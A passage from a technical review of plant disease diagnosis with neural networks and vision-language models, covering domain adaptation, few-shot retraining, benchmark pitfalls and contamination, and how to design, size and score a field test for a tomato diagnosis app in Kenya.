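Labelling photos from every new field is expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation avoids this expense by using labelled photos from one source, such as PlantVillage, and unlabelled photos from the place of use, which are cheap to take.

In the adversarial version, the network turns each photo into a list of features, and a second classifier predicts from those features which collection the photo came from. Training adjusts the features to make the collection hard to predict while keeping the disease easy to predict. Other versions directly reduce the distance between the two collections' features, or have the model label the new photos and then train on those labels. If the model starts with 31% accuracy, about two in three of those labels are wrong unless it discards the low-confidence ones.

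*Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* says that one adaptation method, by Wu and colleagues, achieved excellent results on plant diseases. It also says that adaptation usually needs many unlabelled photos and tends to become less effective as the two collections of photos grow more different, which is when a developer needs it most.

Matching the features can also do harm when the diseases are not equally common in both places. Suppose a classifier is right on every source photo, and half of those photos show blight. If training makes the features of the field photos follow the same distribution, the classifier will label half of the field photos as blighted too. If only 10% of them are, at least 40% of the field photos are healthy leaves with the wrong label. In general, with perfect accuracy on the source and perfectly matched features,

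error in the field ≥ |π_source − π_field|

where π is the prevalence of the disease. This may be why adaptive batch normalization, another method that uses unlabelled photos, made one of Paul's rice networks worse.

The developer also needs some labelled field photos to check whether the adaptation worked. Researchers who choose settings by accuracy on labelled field photos have used those labels, even if the training procedure doesn't.

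### Ten labelled photos per disease

Labelling a few target photos may be a better use of effort. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* used 186,051 source photos and 37,022 target photos of cucumber, tomato and eggplant. Nearly all the target photos came from different fields than the source photos, though for a few diseases the researchers had to use different seasons instead. They took ten labelled target photos per class, 300 in all, and tried several ways of using them. The table gives macro-F1 on the remaining target photos.

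| Crop | No target photos | Added to the training set | Used to retrain the last layer | TMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 47.7 | 64.9 | 68.4 | 77.2 |
| Tomato | 61.5 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Eggplant | 75.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

TMPS is the researchers' own method. It compares each training photo x with one photo from each class, x₁ to x_c, and calculates

Pᵢ = exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖²)

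where f(x) is the list of features for photo x. Training raises P for the correct class, which moves photos of the same disease closer together. With probability p the comparison photo comes from the target field, so the few target photos appear far more often than their number would suggest.

The simplest remedy, retraining the last layer, achieves most of the improvement. It raised macro-F1 by 15.1 points on average, compared with 18.7 for TMPS. For bacterial spot on cucumber, F1 rose from 1.7 to 77.0. The last layer only converts features into labels, so features learned in other fields must already have carried much of the information needed to tell the diseases apart.

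The case for TMPS over retraining depends on the cucumber results, where it led by 8.8 points, compared with about one point on the other two crops. The researchers set p to 0.7 because that value gave the best scores on the target fields. Tuning the method on target photos may explain the one-point leads, but it is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point lead or the much larger improvement from using any target photos at all.

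Every column except the first has a different problem. The researchers picked the ten photos at random and removed only those from the test, so other photos of the same plants may have remained in it. Photos from a different day would have made a stricter test.

The remedy is also more practical for a greenhouse company or regional advisory service, which can have an expert label ten photos of each disease, than for a farmer facing a new outbreak, who has no labelled photos of it. The improvement applies only to fields like the one where the photos were taken.

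### What the network learned from first

Few-shot learning trains a network to recognise new classes from a few examples. In *From laboratory to field*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on various kinds of photo, then tested them on 43 classes of field photos from nine crops. Each test used five classes chosen at random, with five labelled photos of each.

| Earlier training photos | Accuracy on field photos |
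|---|---|
| Leaves of healthy plants | 72.99% |
| Cars | 73.61% |
| Birds | 73.82% |
| PlantVillage | 77.42% |
| Flowers | 78.94% |
| Insect pests | 80.13% |

A network trained on images of cars came within 4 points of one trained on PlantVillage, and a network trained on images of flowers did better than both. Yang and colleagues suggest that PlantVillage's fixed backgrounds don't prepare a network for varied ones. All the networks had also been trained on a general set of everyday photos, which narrows the differences between them.

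The scores around 80% overstate the network's usefulness, because the test is easier than a grower's task of telling apart the diseases of one crop. Of the 903 possible pairs among the 43 classes, only 102 (11%) belong to the same crop. In a typical test, the network therefore had to tell, say, a cotton disease from an apple disease, which it could often do by recognising the plant.

Pretraining on plants can help if the photos are varied enough. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) describes a transformer pretrained on PlantCLEF2022, a large collection of plant images. The model did well on four disease collections and could also recognise diseases it had not been trained on.

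### Why CLIP looks strong in one study and weak in another

CLIP can classify photos zero-shot, without labelled photos for the task. It turns the image and a written description of each disease into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the image's. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with seven networks trained on PlantVillage's potato photos. The 945 test photos showed healthy leaves, early blight and late blight, and came from a phone app, Africa, Peru and the internet.

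| Model | Size of image network (millions of parameters) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| InceptionV3 (CNN) | 23.8 | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (CNN) | 5.3 | 33.7 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 28 | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 86 | 47.1 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 50 | 52.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 86 | 56.6 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86 | 61.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 86 | 66.3 |

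Guessing at random among the three labels would give a macro-F1 of about 32, so the CNNs had learned almost nothing that carried over. The best transformer beat the best CNN by 28 points. Both kinds of network usually score close to 100% on held-out PlantVillage photos, so nearly all of that lead comes from greater robustness.

Benabbas and colleagues attribute the lead to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of an image. The table only weakly supports this. Swin-T also uses attention, but it scored only 5 points higher than ResNet50, which is about the same size. The transformers that did well were two to three times as large, and there was no CNN of that size to compare them with. Scores also depend on luck in training, as EfficientNet-B0's ranged from 14 to 48 across five training runs on different parts of the PlantVillage data.

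CLIP's lead over the best transformer also depends on the measure. ViT-B/16 had a higher AUC (0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for CLIP), so it was better at ranking photos by how likely they were to show each condition. Its predictions also correlated more strongly with the true labels (0.59, compared with 0.49).

Mooraj and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP performed poorly on *AgriPath*. The number of classes explains much of the conflict with other results, because random guessing is right a third of the time with three classes and 1.5% of the time with 65. The larger Qwen model in *AgriPath* shows the same effect, doing far better with four options than with the full list.

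Benabbas and colleagues note that their results also depended heavily on how well the descriptions were worded. They wrote six for each class, such as one of a potato leaf with "concentric brown spots surrounded by yellow halos". Doing the same for 65 classes would take 390 descriptions, many of which would have to distinguish one kind of brown spot from another. If Benabbas and colleagues revised the wording after seeing its results on the test photos, they chose their method partly by using those photos. Their test also covered a single crop, so CLIP didn't have to identify the plant. Its score of 66.3 is good evidence for that narrow task, and a poor score on a broader one wouldn't contradict it.

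### The banana specialist and the generalists

Larger models have not made training on the specific crop unnecessary. *BananaVLM* started from LLaVA, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, and about 8,100 labelled banana photos. Other models turned the photos and labels into some 80,000 questions and answers. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA with LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

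W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A together have about 524,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so one graphics card is enough for training.

| Model | Held-out test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.42% | 20.09% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.08% | 23.90% |
| BananaVLM | 92.21% | 83.28% |

BananaVLM kept 90% of its score on photos from a separate collection, a much smaller loss than most classifiers in this field have had. But its lead over Gemini exaggerates the difference in diagnostic ability. BananaVLM had learned the labels in training, while the Gemini models got no examples and a prompt that asked them to name the disease without listing the possible labels. An answer counted only if it contained the exact label, so "Fusarium wilt" would be marked wrong for a plant labelled "Panama", although they are the same disease. "Black Sigatoka"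 would be marked wrong for the class "Yellow & Black Sigatoka", which supplies 31% of the held-out photos. One open model scored 0.00% on the held-out test, worse than guessing among the nine labels, which suggests that wording was part of the problem.

Gemini fell from 42% on the first test set to 20% on the second, which had a different mix of diseases. Cordana and Pestalotiopsis, two leaf spot diseases, make up 13% of the first set and 45% of the second. The fall isn't a loss of robustness in the usual sense, because Gemini hadn't been trained on either collection.

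A held-out test can reveal little about robustness, as BananaVLM's scores during training show. Between the fifth and seventh passes through the data, its held-out accuracy rose by 1 point, from 91.3% to 92.3%, while its external accuracy rose by 17.5 points, from 65.8% to 83.3%. A developer who saw only the held-out scores might have stopped training early. The researchers used the last version, which was the best on both tests, so they didn't need the external photos to choose it. They describe removing duplicates from the main collection but don't mention checking whether the two collections share photos.

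In *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small VLM, which they fine-tuned on about 11,000 photos of many crops, with explanations that an agricultural engineer had checked. The model labelled 73.1% of 1,000 test photos correctly, but its macro-F1 was 0.466, so it must have done badly on many of the rarer classes.

### Whether a VLM can replace a trained classifier

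Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models have been tested more broadly. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can replace trained classifiers. The current version of the study covers eight recent open models. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored highest on multiple-choice questions, at 54.9%, and a different model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, scored highest on open questions about the same photos, at 35.6%. Naming a class at random from the right dataset would have scored 20.8% on the open questions. YOLO11, a small network trained on ten photos per class, scored 77.3%.

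YOLO11 was trained on ten photos per class from the same datasets as the test photos, so its 77.3% is a score on held-out photos from those datasets. The VLMs had no training on any of them. The comparison therefore applies to someone who can label ten photos per class on their own farm, and its result agrees with those for cucumber, tomato and eggplant. It doesn't show that YOLO11 would do better than the VLMs on an unfamiliar farm.

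The open questions are the better guide to ordinary use, because a farmer doesn't supply a list of options. When a list lacked the right answer but the remaining options were plausible, the VLMs still chose one of them in 32% to 60% of cases.

In *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the errors. A VLM has an image network, which turns a photo into features, and a language model, which turns the features into an answer. They left the image network of Gemma-4-31B unchanged and trained a single linear layer, called a linear probe, to predict labels from its features. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 on diseases, while Gemma's written answers were right 30% of the time. They conclude that the features contain more information than the model's answers express, but note that the two measures are not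 directly comparable.

The probe was also trained on labelled photos from the same datasets as the test photos, and it chose among the classes of all 118 datasets at once. If the features reveal which dataset a photo came from, perhaps through its background or lighting, the probe can narrow 962 classes down to about eight without using any symptoms. A random forest can find the same shortcut at the edges of PlantVillage photos. Training the probe on some collections and testing it on others would show how much of the 0.68 reflects disease.

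If the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, better instructions might help. Ranario, Smith and colleagues had Gemma write notes on its successes and mistakes and read them before answering. Accuracy on diseases rose from 29.7% to 30.2%. Of the 192 disease classes that the notes didn't cover, accuracy improved on 43 and fell on 45. Making the model work through a fixed checklist of symptoms lowered its accuracy to 23.0%.

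### Giving a frontier model similar cases

Examples seem to help more than instructions. Arshad, Jubery and colleagues found in *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Specialized Agricultural Tasks* (2024) that examples from the correct category raised F1 by 15.38% on average. But in practice nobody knows the correct category in advance, so a program has to estimate which examples are relevant.

*MACE* (Roy, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, tested in November 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model first describes the symptoms in each labelled reference photo without access to the label. It describes the new photo in the same way, and the program finds the four stored descriptions that share the most distinctive words with it. Sonnet then gets the new photo, general information about the symptoms of each candidate disease, and the four descriptions with their labels.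 The baseline is a version of *SAGE* that supplies only the general information.

| Method | Photos from the same collections as the references | Photos from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the label of the most similar photo | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Sonnet with general symptom information | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| Adding the labels of four similar cases | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Adding labels and descriptions (MACE) | 62.2% | 57.0% |

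The first row shows why the middle column is a poor guide. Copying a label involves no diagnosis, but it beat Sonnet's baseline by 10 points when the references came from the same collections, even after the researchers had removed near-copies. It fell well behind when the references came from different collections.

MACE improved on the baseline by 19.4 points in the familiar collections and 6.3 points in the new ones, so about a third of the improvement carried over. In the new collections, the gain was 21 points for rice, mango and tomato but zero for the other seven crops, where the reference cases corrected 31 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 31 new ones. The new photos of those seven crops all came from Bugwood, an online library of photos of pests and plant diseases. The four reference cases included the true disease for only about two thirds of these photos, and wrong cases tend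 to mislead the model. Roy and colleagues can't separate the effect of the crops from that of the library.

Roy and colleagues tested only two models, both from Anthropic, and stronger ones were already available, so 57% accuracy isn't the limit of what VLMs can do. No plant pathologist reviewed the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. But the result shows that a recent frontier model, even with a list of candidate diseases and relevant reference material, named the wrong disease in more than four out of ten photos from new collections.

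### Test photos in the pretraining data

Developers of VLMs collect images and captions from the web, where PlantVillage has been available since 2015. A model may therefore have been trained on a test photo paired with the name of the disease. Such leakage is harder to find than a duplicate in a training folder because few outsiders can search the pretraining data.

In the potato test, 281 of the 945 photos (30%) came from the internet. Suppose CLIP had seen all of them and got 95% right, while its accuracy on new photos was 60%. Its overall accuracy would be

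0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% ≈ 70%

which is 10 points too high. No one has shown that this happened, and separate scores for the four sources would help to settle it. The possibility matters most for close comparisons, such as CLIP's lead of 5 points over a transformer that had learned from ImageNet and PlantVillage.

Contamination could also affect Sonnet's results. With only general symptom information, it scored 12.9 points higher on the Bugwood photos than on photos from the other new collections. Bugwood's captioned photos may have been in its training data, or the library may contain clearer pictures of typical symptoms. Roy and colleagues removed near-copies from the reference cases, but that does not address any overlap between the test photos and Sonnet's training data.

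This doubt applies less to low scores, because training on the test photos would normally raise a score. If Gemini's training data included some of the banana photos, its 20% would overstate its ability.

The most convincing test would use photos that have never been online. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the gap between controlled and field photos persists after standard remedies, and that almost no published study has tested a diagnostic system on private photos taken by a robot working on a farm. The John Innes Centre holds more than 18,000 CerealConv photos that are not in the public sample. These could provide such a test for wheat, as long as nobody has posted them elsewhere.

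## How to design a test that supports a claim about field use

Using photos that have never been online rules out contamination, but the test result also depends on who took the photos, who labelled them and which ones the score leaves out. Suppose a developer wants to know whether their tomato app is ready for release in Kirinyaga, a county in central Kenya where many smallholders grow tomatoes. The app can answer "early blight", "late blight", "bacterial spot", "healthy" or "none of these".

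### Stating the claim

The developer should write down the claim before anyone collects photos. For example, the claim could be that version 1 of the app gives the right answer at least 75% of the time when tomato growers in Kirinyaga use their own phones during the March to May rains to photograph plants they want advice on. A good result would not be evidence about irrigated crops in the dry season, neighbouring counties or version 2.

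Medicine has a model for this in DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early studies of AI systems in live clinical use. Researchers who follow its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, describe the medical condition, current practice, the intended patients and users, and where the system fits into care. A developer who has only a score on held-out data should claim less, as Ahmed and Abbas did.

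### Farms, farmers and photos

The test photos will resemble users' photos only if they come from similar people and farms. The developer should draw farms at random from a list of the county's tomato growers rather than rely on volunteers, who may have newer phones and healthier crops. Any list leaves some people out, such as tenants or women who farm land registered to their husbands. HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) describes guidance that medical datasets should come with a plain-language summary, including which groups are missing and why. The developer should provide the same kind of summary for the tomato test.

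The test photos should be ones that farmers took themselves, without a researcher wiping the leaf or choosing the angle. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.16 million photos that farmers had sent to Digital Green's chatbot, Farmer.Chat. Some showed a single leaf, and others showed a whole field, a hand or a farm animal. An automatic quality check rejected 46.8% of the photos it assessed.

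Researchers often remove low-quality photos from their tests. In *Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Deep Learning*, Krishna, Machado and colleagues (2025) collected test photos from the web and discarded the low-quality ones. Their network, trained on PlantDoc, scored 73.31% on held-out PlantDoc photos and 76.77% on the web photos. The web test was slightly easier, perhaps because of the filtering or because it had 16 classes instead of 27.

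The test of the tomato app should count every photo a farmer sends, including those the app rejects. Farmer.Chat's system rejected 18.3% of submissions from Kenya and 45.0% from India. An app that was right on 80% of the remaining photos would be right on 65% of all submissions in Kenya and 44% in India. Some farmers will send a better photo when asked, so the test should also record how many do and whether the second attempt succeeds.

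The test also needs plants with problems outside the app's list, such as a tomato plant that lacks nitrogen, for which the right answer is "none of these". In the Farmer.Chat data, insects made up 35.8% of labelled problems and nutrient deficiencies 10.3%. *AgroVisNet* chose diseased plots in advance, which helps with training labels but leaves out the plants most likely to cause false alarms.

A sample of farmers' photos may contain too few mild cases to measure how well the app does on them. The developer can ask technicians to find more, then weight the photos so that the average reflects the mix farmers actually take. If mild cases make up 10% of farmers' photos but 30% of the enlarged test set, each mild photo should get a weight of 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and each other photo 0.90/0.70 = 1.29.

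### New farms and a later season

The developer should keep test farms out of the training data and test in a later season, to make it harder for a model to score well without recognising disease. In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, Kang (2026) examined a Korean collection in which each greenhouse photo came with sensor readings, and many photos shared the same readings. A classifier given only the readings, with no photo, had a macro-F1 of 0.885 on a random split. Its score fell to 0.653 when Kang kept all photos with the same readings on one side of the split. On the split from an earlier study, a classifier given only the date and time matched the score of a model that combined photos with sensor data.

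The tomato developer can run a similar check by training a simple program on the date, location and phone model alone. If this program scores almost as well as the app on the test farms, the test is weak evidence that the app recognises disease. Knowing which disease is common this month can still help with diagnosis, but a different disease may be common at the same time next year.

Kumar, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection*, give an example of splitting training and test photos by place. They trained a network on chilli photos from one Indian village and tested it on 760 photos from two others, taken with three phones not used for the training photos. It scored 95.13%. However, the task had only three classes (healthy, and early and severe symptoms of one virus), and all the photos came from the same six months.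 The result is evidence that the network can work in new villages and with new phones, but the test didn't cover a new season.

A split by farm works only if each disease appears on several farms. The tomato photos in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* came from experimental plots dedicated to particular diseases. Inoculation records make the disease labels reliable, but a model could learn to recognise the plot instead of the disease.

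The developer should also finish the app before looking at the test results. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* describes using the same 772 photos both to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy, and acknowledges this biases the score upwards.

### Checking the labels

For the labels to be trustworthy, a plant pathologist who hasn't seen the app's answer should examine each plant soon after the farmer photographs it. A laboratory can then test some of the plants. Testing only those on which the app and the pathologist disagree would miss the mistakes they share. In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* lists selective laboratory confirmation and excluding unclear results among the main weaknesses of the studies it reviewed.

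A better plan is to test every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the app and the pathologist agree on 710 of 910 photos. The laboratory tests the plants in the other 200 photos and finds that the app was right about 90. It also tests a random 71 of the 710 and confirms 64. The estimated accuracy is

(90 + 710 × 64/71) / 910 = 80.2%

This takes 271 tests instead of 910. But the sample of 71 alone adds a margin of error of about 5 points, so a developer who can run more tests should use them on the agreements.

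Ganesh and colleagues used a cheaper method, in which five AI models voted on each label. The models declined to name the problem in more than half of their disease answers, so many photos got no disease label and were left out of the diagnosis score. If those were the hardest photos, the scores on the rest are too high. Scoring an app against such labels also measures its agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes.

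### How many farms

If the app is right about 80% of the time and the photos are independent, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of 5 points is

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

A score of 80% would then support the claim of at least 75%. But photos from one farm share a crop variety, a phone and often a disease, so if the app gets one wrong, it is more likely to get the next one wrong too. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within farms than between them, and 1 if the app gets either all or none of a farm's photos right. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the factor by which a clustered sample has to grow, where m is the number of photos per farm:

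design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 photos per farm and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test needs 246 × 3.7, or about 910 photos.

| Photos per farm | Design effect | Photos needed | Farms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 541 | 109 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 910 | 91 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1,650 | 83 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 3,860 | 78 |

Taking more photos on each farm soon stops helping. Even with unlimited photos per farm, the test would need 246 × 0.3, or about 74 farms. The cheapest number per farm is roughly

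m = √((cost per farm / cost per photo) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If adding a farm costs 20 times as much as adding a photo, this gives about 7.

The ρ of 0.3 is an assumption that a pilot should check. With 10 photos per farm, the test would need 268 photos if ρ were 0.01 and 1,574 if it were 0.6. Madden and Hughes (1999) describe methods for sampling diseased plants that allow for clustering, including ways to adjust the sample size during sampling. But their ρ measures how strongly diseased plants cluster, and the app's errors could cluster more or less strongly.

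Villages can matter as well as farms. Kumar and colleagues' 760 photos came from two villages, about 380 from each. If ρ between villages were only 0.01, those photos would carry as much information as about 159 independent ones. Two villages are too few to estimate ρ reliably.

A sample large enough to estimate overall accuracy may be too small to estimate recall for one disease. If 10% of the 910 photos show late blight, the test has 91 late blight photos. With about three photos from each affected farm, the margin of error for late blight recall is around 10 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 late blight photos, so the developer would have to seek out affected farms and weight the results to account for that.

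### Scoring the answers

The report should start with a table comparing the app's answers with the true conditions. STARD, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, includes this table among the items to report, but *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies gave too few figures to build one. The tomato app's table also needs a column for photos that the app rejected or gave no answer for.

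The results that Ganesh and colleagues report for 7,636 photos show why. They counted a missing answer as wrong, so that no system could raise its score by answering less often. Separating the two kinds of failure changes the comparison:

| System | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaViT-Base, trained on farmers' photos | 73.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Plantix | 42.6% | 36.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 42.5% | 17.2% |
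| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.1% | 14.7% | 46.3% |

Plantix and Gemini were right about equally often, but Gemini gave more than twice as many wrong answers. DaViT-Base was right far more often than Plantix, but it was also wrong slightly more often because it never declined to answer. It would still be the better choice unless a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as no answer. These scores use strict name matching. DaViT-Base also had an advantage because it was trained on labels made mostly by the same panel.

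Some wrong answers also cost more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos show late blight, a missed case costs the farmer $50 in lost crop, and a needless spray costs $5. The table compares two imaginary apps with two things a farmer might do without an app.

| Source of decision | Missed cases | Needless sprays | Accuracy | Cost per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 60 | 140 | 80% | $3.70 |
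| App B | 20 | 180 | 80% | $1.90 |
| Farmer's own judgement | 80 | 30 | 89% | $4.15 |
| Spraying every time | 0 | 900 | 10% | $4.50 |

The apps are equally accurate, but App B's errors cost about half as much. The farmer's judgement is the most accurate of the four, but its errors cost more than either app's because the farmer misses so many cases.

Nobody knows these costs exactly, and they change with tomato prices, so the developer should report the range over which the conclusion holds. App B is the cheapest option as long as a missed case costs between 2.5 and 36 times as much as a needless spray. Needless spraying can also harm other people, by polluting water or making pests resistant, and the calculation leaves this out.

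An average can also hide a group for whom the app works badly. In *Beyond the model*, Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by gender and social group, including whether people can use and understand a tool. Results for the tomato app should also be reported by phone type and disease severity. If half of the 910 photos came from women, the margin of error would be about 7 points for each sex and 10 points for the difference between them. The developer would need a larger sample to detect smaller differences.

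### Comparing advice and testing its use

The test should compare the app's score with that of whatever farmers would otherwise rely on. Reviewers use QUADAS-C to judge studies that compare diagnostic tests. They check whether both tests covered the same cases or cases assigned at random, and whether the people interpreting each test were unaware of the other's result. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that QUADAS-C covers comparisons between a model and a clinician, and between assisted and unassisted readings. In Kirinyaga, farmers would record their own diagnosis before opening the app, and an extension officer would examine the same plant without seeing either answer. Advice from agrovets, the shops that sell farm supplies, may belong in the comparison too, since one Kenyan farmer told 60 Decibels that users could confirm Farmer.Chat's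 recommendations with them.

Before an expensive trial, the developer should watch a few farmers use the app to find problems that an accuracy score would not reveal. In one advisory app that Kpodo and colleagues describe, users often tapped the text labels instead of the icons, so they had trouble finding the buttons for temperature, prices and language.

If the app recommends treatments, the recommendations need a separate check. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, report that standard language models give unsupported recommendations and advice too generic to act on. A common approach is to check replies against reference questions and answers, and the 2026 report *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* includes sets of these. Precision Development's *Evaluating AI for Learning* describes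 using a language model to score a chatbot's replies against reference answers, while experts score some of the same replies to check the model's scores. This method is quick enough to repeat after each update, but it can't show what farmers do with the advice.

Testing whether an app helps farmers takes a trial in which some farmers get the app and others don't. The developer should assign whole villages at random, since neighbours share advice. A useful model is the medical trial described in *Taking a closer look*, which tested whether an app helped doctors in urgent care, using an expert panel's diagnoses as the standard. The researchers calculated that they needed 670 patients to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%, then multiplied that number by a design effect of 1.35 and increased it again to allow for dropouts.

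For the tomato trial, the main outcome could be whether farmers give the plant the right treatment. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with the same statistical power would take about 1,030 farmers if their outcomes were independent. With 20 farmers per village and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same village, the design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs about 2,010 farmers in 100 villages. The trial should also record pesticide use and harvests, although detecting a change in yield might require more farmers.

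Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for different kinds of study. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI, which covers trial results, including how people interacted with the system and what errors occurred. Following these guidelines makes a study easier to judge, but a badly designed study can still follow them fully.

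### Release and monitoring

A staged release limits the damage that a bad app can do. The tomato app could first run silently, with its answers recorded but not shown. Extension officers could use it next, then a few hundred farmers who can reach an officer, and then the whole county. The developer should set the condition for each step in advance. For example, the release might proceed only if experts find no dangerous recommendations in 300 randomly chosen answers. If 1% of the app's answers were dangerous, its chance of passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

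After an app is released, most of the photos it receives never get a true label. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) reports a panel's view that such systems need continuous validation by people who know the field, but those people can visit only a few farms. Some warning signs need no labels, including the share of photos that the app rejects, the share in which it can't identify the crop, and how often it names each disease. If the rejection rate is normally 18% and 1,000 photos arrive in a week, a change of more than about 7 points would be unusual, assuming a design effect of 3.7. A new phone might have become popular, or heavy rain might have darkened the photos. Accuracy could also fall without changing the rejection rate, for example if a new disease looks like early blight.

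Feedback from farmers arrives late, and only some of them give it. Suppose 1,000 farmers get a diagnosis, 300 reply to a message two weeks later, and 240 of those say it was right. That is 80% of the replies. But the developer knows nothing about the other 700 farmers, so the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, even if every reply is correct. The developer could phone a random 100 of the 700. If 60 of them say the diagnosis was right, the estimate for all 1,000 falls to 66%.

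Farmers can be mistaken too, so a pathologist should visit a few randomly chosen users before treatment changes the symptoms. Visiting 25 farms a month would provide 100 diagnoses in four months, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That sample would reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, but probably not a fall to 75%. When the warning signs change or an audit finds a serious error, the developer can send the affected cases to officers or return to the previous version while investigating.

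### Cost, delay and independence

The trial with 2,000 farmers is the expensive part for a small developer, and cheaper tests can first eliminate apps that aren't ready for it. The accuracy test is fairly modest, since its 910 photos are less than 2% of the 52,000 that CABI and its partner collected to train Plantix in Tamil Nadu. Several developers could also share one regional test, although an app that guides the user's camera would need photos taken through the app itself.

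The test photos will also become outdated as phones, tomato varieties and diseases change. The developer can keep the same design and replace some of the photos each season. Scoring the old and new versions of the model on the same recent photos would show whether an update helped. If the developer repeatedly used those scores to choose updates, the photos would gradually act as training data, so some should be kept out of those choices.

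Delay is a more serious objection, because farmers without an adviser may lose crops while they wait for a useful app. Precision Development calls a randomised trial or another impact evaluation "an essential final step" before delivery at scale. One compromise is to release the app to villages in random order and use the villages still waiting as the comparison group. The evidence required should also depend on the possible harm. An app that suggests showing a plant to an officer could reach farmers sooner than one that tells them which chemical to spray.

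Developers who test their own products choose the photos, the labels and the scoring rule, and even careful developers can introduce a bias. Ganesh and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, excluded Plantix and their two fine-tuned models from the panel that voted on the labels. They also excluded photos labelled with Plantix's stored answer from the diagnosis score, but GPT-5.4 was both on the panel and among the models tested. For crop identification, they left out the 12.5% of photos on which Plantix's crop classifier gave no answer. Counting those as wrong would have lowered Plantix's score from 91.5% to about 80%, so this choice favoured the system they wanted to replace.

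Outside bodies can make some of these choices. The Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois runs AI AgriBench, which scores farm advice tools on expert-reviewed questions and publishes a ranking. The questions come from American university extension publications, so a high rank would be weak evidence of how well a tool handles tomatoes in Kirinyaga. CGIAR's GAIA project planned a working version of its toolkit for generative AI developers by mid-2026 and a full launch in early 2027. The UN's FAO says its role is to help countries develop regulation, data policies and ethical guidelines. For the tomato app, a university or the county's extension service could draw the farm sample, keep the test photos private and publish the result whether or not the app passes.

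## How far the lessons hold for other AI systems

Developers of many other AI systems also treat a score on held-out data as evidence that the system will work in practice. Plant disease models are a useful warning for them only if the same four premises fail. In a hospital, for example, the premises are that the test cases resemble its patients, that a model can score well only by recognising the illness, that the labels are correct and apply to the right unit, and that staff can act on the answers and catch errors. The medical cases described here are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how a premise fails outside farming but not how often.

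### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

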